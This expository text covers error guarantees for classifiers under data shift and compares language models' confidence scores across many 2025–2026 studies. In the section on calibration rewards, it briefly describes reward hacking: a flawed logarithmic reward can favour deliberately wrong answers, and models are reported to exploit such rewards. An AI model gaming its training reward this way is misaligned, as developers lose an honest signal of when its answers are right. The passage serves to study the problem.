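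No method can guarantee low error rates after an arbitrary change in the data while still labelling every input. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews the theory and concludes that a guarantee requires either assumptions about the change or a classifier that can abstain. One approach, PQ learning, uses labelled data from the old source and unlabelled data from the new one to find a classifier that makes few errors on the new data and rejects little of the old. It assumes no relation between the two sources, but it may have to reject nearly all the new data if they look nothing like the old.

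If only the mix of inputs changes, we can adjust the threshold without new labels. Suppose 10% of the accepted photographs in the labelled sample were taken at night, and the error rate is 1% by day and 11% at night, or 2% overall. If the share of night photographs among accepted inputs rises to 40%, the error rate becomes 5%. We can predict this increase by giving each night photograph in the sample a weight of 4 and each day photograph a weight of 2/3, and then raise the threshold. The weighted estimate is less precise, because the weighted sample is only about as informative as an unweighted one half its size.

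Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control stays valid with such weights if the weights are known and each input's label probabilities have not changed. Bai and Jin also extend their method to this case. Practitioners usually have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data.

Priye and colleagues measured how much this matters for networks that sort customer requests by intent. They set thresholds for 90% precision, the share of accepted labels that are right, and then raised the share of requests that fit no known intent to 30%. With the old thresholds, precision fell to 75.3%. Exact weights raised it to 93.5%, with 45.5% of requests accepted. With estimated weights, 68.7% of requests were accepted, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

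They also simulated a change in the labels by turning some confident correct predictions into errors. Weights can't help here, because the inputs stayed the same. When the change affected 5% of cases, new labels restored a precision of 91.3% at a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed the test, so the system had to reject everything.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds on small language models that choose from a list of options, under changes that included unfamiliar topics, different class frequencies, requests that fit no option, and reworded or reordered options. It used Learn then Test, with a δ of 0.1, to set the thresholds on familiar tasks and two extra tasks that stood in for unknown changes. Each model had 27 tests, from nine changed test sets and three training runs. The table shows the results for an error limit of 10%.

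| Rule | Coverage, 0.6B model | Error rate | Tests over the limit | Coverage, 4B model | Error rate | Tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43% | 16.0% | 15 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Learned score, stricter threshold | 35% | 5.2% | 3 | 52% | 3.6% | 2 |
| Conformal sets with one label | 54% | 24.5% | 14 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |

The learned score predicts errors from several features, including the entropy, the margin and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues suggest it did better than the MSP because a single MSP threshold doesn't suit tasks with very different numbers of options. The stricter rule sets one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the extra tasks, then applies the higher one to every input. This reduced coverage only slightly, but Saeed and colleagues came up with the rule only after seeing the results,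 so it needs a new test.

Conformal sets did badly partly because their guarantee covers all inputs, not just the accepted ones. Conformal prediction gives each input a set of labels, built so that a chosen share of the sets, say 90%, contain the right label. The rule here accepts an input if its set has only one label. Out of 1,000 inputs, 100 sets may miss the right label. If 500 sets have one label and all 100 misses are among them, 20% of the accepted labels are wrong, even if the data haven't changed.

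With the same learned score on the 0.6B model and a limit of 5%, no threshold passed the test when only the familiar tasks were used to set it, because the labelled samples were too small. The system stayed within the limit only by rejecting everything. In one run, the strictest threshold failed and ended the sequence, although later ones would have passed. More labels from familiar tasks wouldn't have solved the problem on every test set, because even the most confident 5% of the model's choices were wrong 30% to 60% of the time on bank customers' requests and financial news.

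A guarantee based on old data doesn't cover data that have changed, so a system needs a way to notice changes. Saeed and colleagues compared how often a model predicted each class in recent inputs with how often it had predicted that class before. This method needs no labelled data, and it detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequency that were missed by monitoring confidence and input features. It can't detect a change in the right answers when the inputs and predictions stay the same. Labelling a sample of inputs can reveal such a change, but may take too long. In Priye and colleagues' experiment, a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic noticed a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

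## How good are language models' confidence scores for classification?

Language models' confidence scores often help decide which answers to reject, but they seldom match accuracy without correction, and their quality varies greatly between models. No kind of score is always best. In 2026, the confidence that some models stated in words ranked their answers better than agreement among ten repeated answers did, while for other models it was nearly useless. Stated confidence also takes so few values that moving the threshold often changes coverage only in large jumps.

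A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To use it as a classifier, we put the input and the possible labels into a prompt and read the label from the reply. Multiple-choice and short factual questions can be treated as classification too, because each reply is either right or wrong.

### Four kinds of score

The first kind is the token probability, which comes from a softmax over all the tokens the model could write next. Suppose the softmax gives the options A to D of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.62, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.08 is spread over all other tokens. Dividing A's probability by the four options' total of 0.92 gives A a score of 0.67.

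The probability that a model will give an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.41. Long answers therefore get low scores just for being long, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.74 here. The geometric mean, however, is not the probability that the model will give the answer.

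A language model can also split the probability of one answer among several phrasings. A model asked who wrote *Middlemarch* might reply "George Eliot" with probability 0.50, "It was George Eliot" with probability 0.20, and "Mary Ann Evans", the author's real name, with probability 0.15. The first phrasing has a probability of only 0.50, although the model gives the right answer 85% of the time.

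Sampling avoids this problem. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 replies to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, mostly with the help of a second language model. The confidence score is the share of replies in the largest group. But generating 50 replies takes about 50 times as much compute as generating one, and if the true share is 0.70, the estimate still has a standard error of 0.06. With ten replies, the score can take at most ten values.

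The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it for one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a typical prompt, in which the model is asked to rate how likely its answer is to be correct as a whole number from 0 to 100. Other prompts have the model choose from phrases such as "almost certain".

Finally, we can train a separate predictor on the model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text. This predictor is usually a linear probe, a logistic regression that estimates whether the answer is right. This method requires answers labelled right or wrong and access to the hidden states.

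Many commercial models allow neither this nor access to token probabilities. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) could read token probabilities for only two of the nine models they tested in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*.

### Token probabilities depend on the prompt

Studies before 2025 disagreed about which score was better. Kim and Kang (2026) recount in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues (2024) preferred token probabilities for less common questions. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among samples better than stated confidence.

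Kim and Kang show that such comparisons can depend on the text before the answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed, and measured the probability of the same answers after different prompts. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
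|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |

The two token probabilities have almost the same ECE but err in opposite directions. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question, usually below the accuracy, and 0.73 after the original prompt, always above it. Ranking predictions by token probability worked less well than ranking them by stated confidence when the bare question was used, but better when the original prompt was used.

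Most of the change in ranking came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess. A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability because of its style. It seems sensible to measure token probabilities using the same prompt that produced the answer. A threshold chosen with one prompt may not suit another.

### Stated confidence comes in jumps

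Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, three values made up 78% to 92% of the replies. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 42% of the time. Its scores ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.88, and had an ECE of 0.08.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence score of 100 in 68% of cases. It was right in 79% of those cases, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. If these figures came from a single dataset, the AUROC could be at most about 0.6, so the average of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report over three datasets is hard to explain.

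Ties like these limit which coverage levels a threshold can reach, as they do after histogram binning. If 20% of a model's predictions score 100 and 58% score 95, a threshold can accept 20% or 78% of them, but no share in between.

Sun and colleagues measured stated confidence in 25 combinations of model and two-class task. The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions, some biomedical, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 different thresholds, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of predictions shared the most common score.

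Sun and colleagues found that asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six cases they tried. A coarser scale may work better. Dai and Wang found that, for every model, scores from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than scores from 0 to 100, on a measure that adjusts for task difficulty.

Another remedy is to query the model ten times with different sub-questions and combine the replies by logistic regression. This raised the median number of thresholds from 6 to 228. But it gave a better AURC than stated confidence in only 10 of the 25 cases, and a worse one in 12. The largest gain was for a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose AURC on the sentence task fell from 0.257 to 0.099. Some of this gain may come from better labels, because the regression also chooses the label.

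### Comparing the scores

For current commercial models, the most useful comparison is between stated confidence and agreement among samples, since neither requires access to the model's internals. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares the two on four models, with ten samples per question.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
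| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.734 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.749 | 0.025 | 0.090 |

Agreement was better only for the oldest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because newer models give the same answer more consistently, even when it is wrong, so sampling reveals fewer of their errors.

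Stated confidence did worse in two other comparisons in the same paper, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.75. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better calibrated than Gemini 3.5 Flash (an ECE of 0.075 against 0.159) but ranked its answers less well (an AUROC of 0.670 against 0.748). In that comparison, Gemini's scores would be more useful for rejecting doubtful answers, after recalibration.

Token probabilities, where available, can be better confidence scores than stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for recalibrated token probabilities. Stated confidence also had a higher ECE, at 0.16 to 0.27 compared with 0.03 to 0.11. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.032 or less, but couldn't raise its AUROC to the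 level of the token probabilities.

Linear probes on models' hidden states have also given better calibrated scores than the models' stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports this for two families of open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. The models were then trained to state the probe's score themselves, so users don't need access to the hidden states. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were wrong. It also did not detect errors that the model repeated consistently.

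### Why post-training can harm calibration

Developers first train a base language model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually includes instruction tuning on examples of good replies, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of replies people prefer.

Early work found that post-training harmed calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tasks. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF distorts some predictions more than others.

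The early studies disagree about which training step harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning did, and that RLHF afterwards did little further harm. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and the version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The quality of the instruction data may explain part of the difference, since the 2023 study found that poorly distributed synthetic examples did more harm.

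Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation. Suppose that when 70% of a base model's replies agree, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. If we count only whether the reply is the shared answer, the log loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability of that answer to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training on the log loss should find this kind of improvement if the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. Rewarding preferred replies doesn't create the same pressure to correct the probabilities.

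More than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models supported this account. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

Base models also became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. This fits the explanation, because a model can't easily predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. These models were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of their replies.

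Post-training with RLHF can also teach language models to state high confidence. RLHF uses a reward model, a second network trained to predict which replies people prefer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favoured replies with high stated confidence, whatever their quality.

### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models stated better calibrated confidence in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. On trivia questions, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.084 and 0.675 for GLM-4, its ordinary version.

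The improvement wasn't just due to higher accuracy. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was right less often than GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its stated confidence was still better on both measures. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to reasoning steps that explore alternatives and revise answers. When they removed those steps, calibration got much worse.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, examined four models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. All were overconfident on hard questions, and often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. This is consistent with Yoon and colleagues, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still be overconfident.

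More reasoning improved calibration when it also improved accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On obscure factual questions, where thinking longer can't supply a missing fact, accuracy hardly rose and the ECE increased. *Don't Think Twice!* (2025) also found that larger thinking budgets made models more overconfident when they judged statements about climate science.

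Reasoning causes a different problem for token probabilities. The reasoning often states the answer before the model writes its final answer, so the final answer's tokens get a high probability whether or not it is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that this tends to make token probabilities worse for ranking answers from models that work with images and text. *Complexity-aware fine-tuning* (2025) found that step-by-step answers were more often right, but that a score from a single-token answer without reasoning predicted errors better.

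### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 as well, and subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = z − (q − z)²,

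where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right therefore earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. The model does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its true probability.

Some calibration rewards, however, can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose we add to the reward for correctness the logarithm of the stated confidence q when the answer is right, and of 1 − q when it is wrong. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, then earns −0.31 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit flawed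 confidence rewards on practical datasets. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward but applies it only to the confidence in an answer the model has already given.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. They compared its stated confidence with other scores, on these questions and on six other datasets. The first four rows of the table are for a model they rewarded only for right answers.

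| Score | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second language model trained to predict errors | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence after the calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

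The calibration reward turned stated confidence from a useless score into a good one, while accuracy on the training task hardly changed (62.1% against 63.0%). Token probability still ranked answers best on that task, despite an ECE of 0.36. Recalibrating it on held-out answers would probably have removed much of that error, but the comparison doesn't include this simple step. On the other datasets, the calibration reward gave the best ranking and the lowest ECE, although 0.21 is still large.

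Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this kind of training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model rarely stated a confidence below 0.5 before training, and low values stayed rare because reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model actually tries. Training mostly moved the model's replies among a few high values, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

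Their remedy is to first fine-tune the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence by averaging the fraction of answers that are right with 1 if that answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one gets 0.3.

Adding this stage before training with the reward of Damani and colleagues lowered the average ECE on eight mathematics benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight general benchmarks, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. On the general benchmarks, the fine-tuning alone nearly halved the original model's ECE, from 0.47 to 0.25, but lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

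### Should we rely on stated confidence?

The best argument for stated confidence is that it needs only one reply and works with any model, because it requires no access to the model's internals. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it also ranked answers better than ten samples did. If stated confidence is too high on average, it can be corrected using held-out examples.

Some recent models also state sensible probabilities without correction. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which could only be guessed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these results don't measure calibration alone.

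The main argument against relying on these scores is that a good result for one model or task is weak evidence about another. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) compared accuracy on all answers with accuracy on the 30% in which each model was most confident. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7%, and GPT-5.4's from 92.4% to 96.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did very well on ConfidenceBench, gained almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 55.1%, so rejecting its least confident answers would have removed mostly correct ones. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), only one of five models, a version of Gemini, stated confidence that ranked answers much better than chance.

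*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* argues that a model's stated confidence reflects how firmly it will stick to an answer more than whether the answer is right. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), models in the experiment answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, while recalibrated token probabilities did track correctness. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence barely separated right answers from plausible wrong ones.

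A user can check a particular model's confidence scores with a modest number of labelled cases. With 500 answers, 50 of them wrong, a useless score has an AUROC of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish it from a score as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.85. The check has to use the real task and prompt, and the user should repeat it whenever the provider updates the model.
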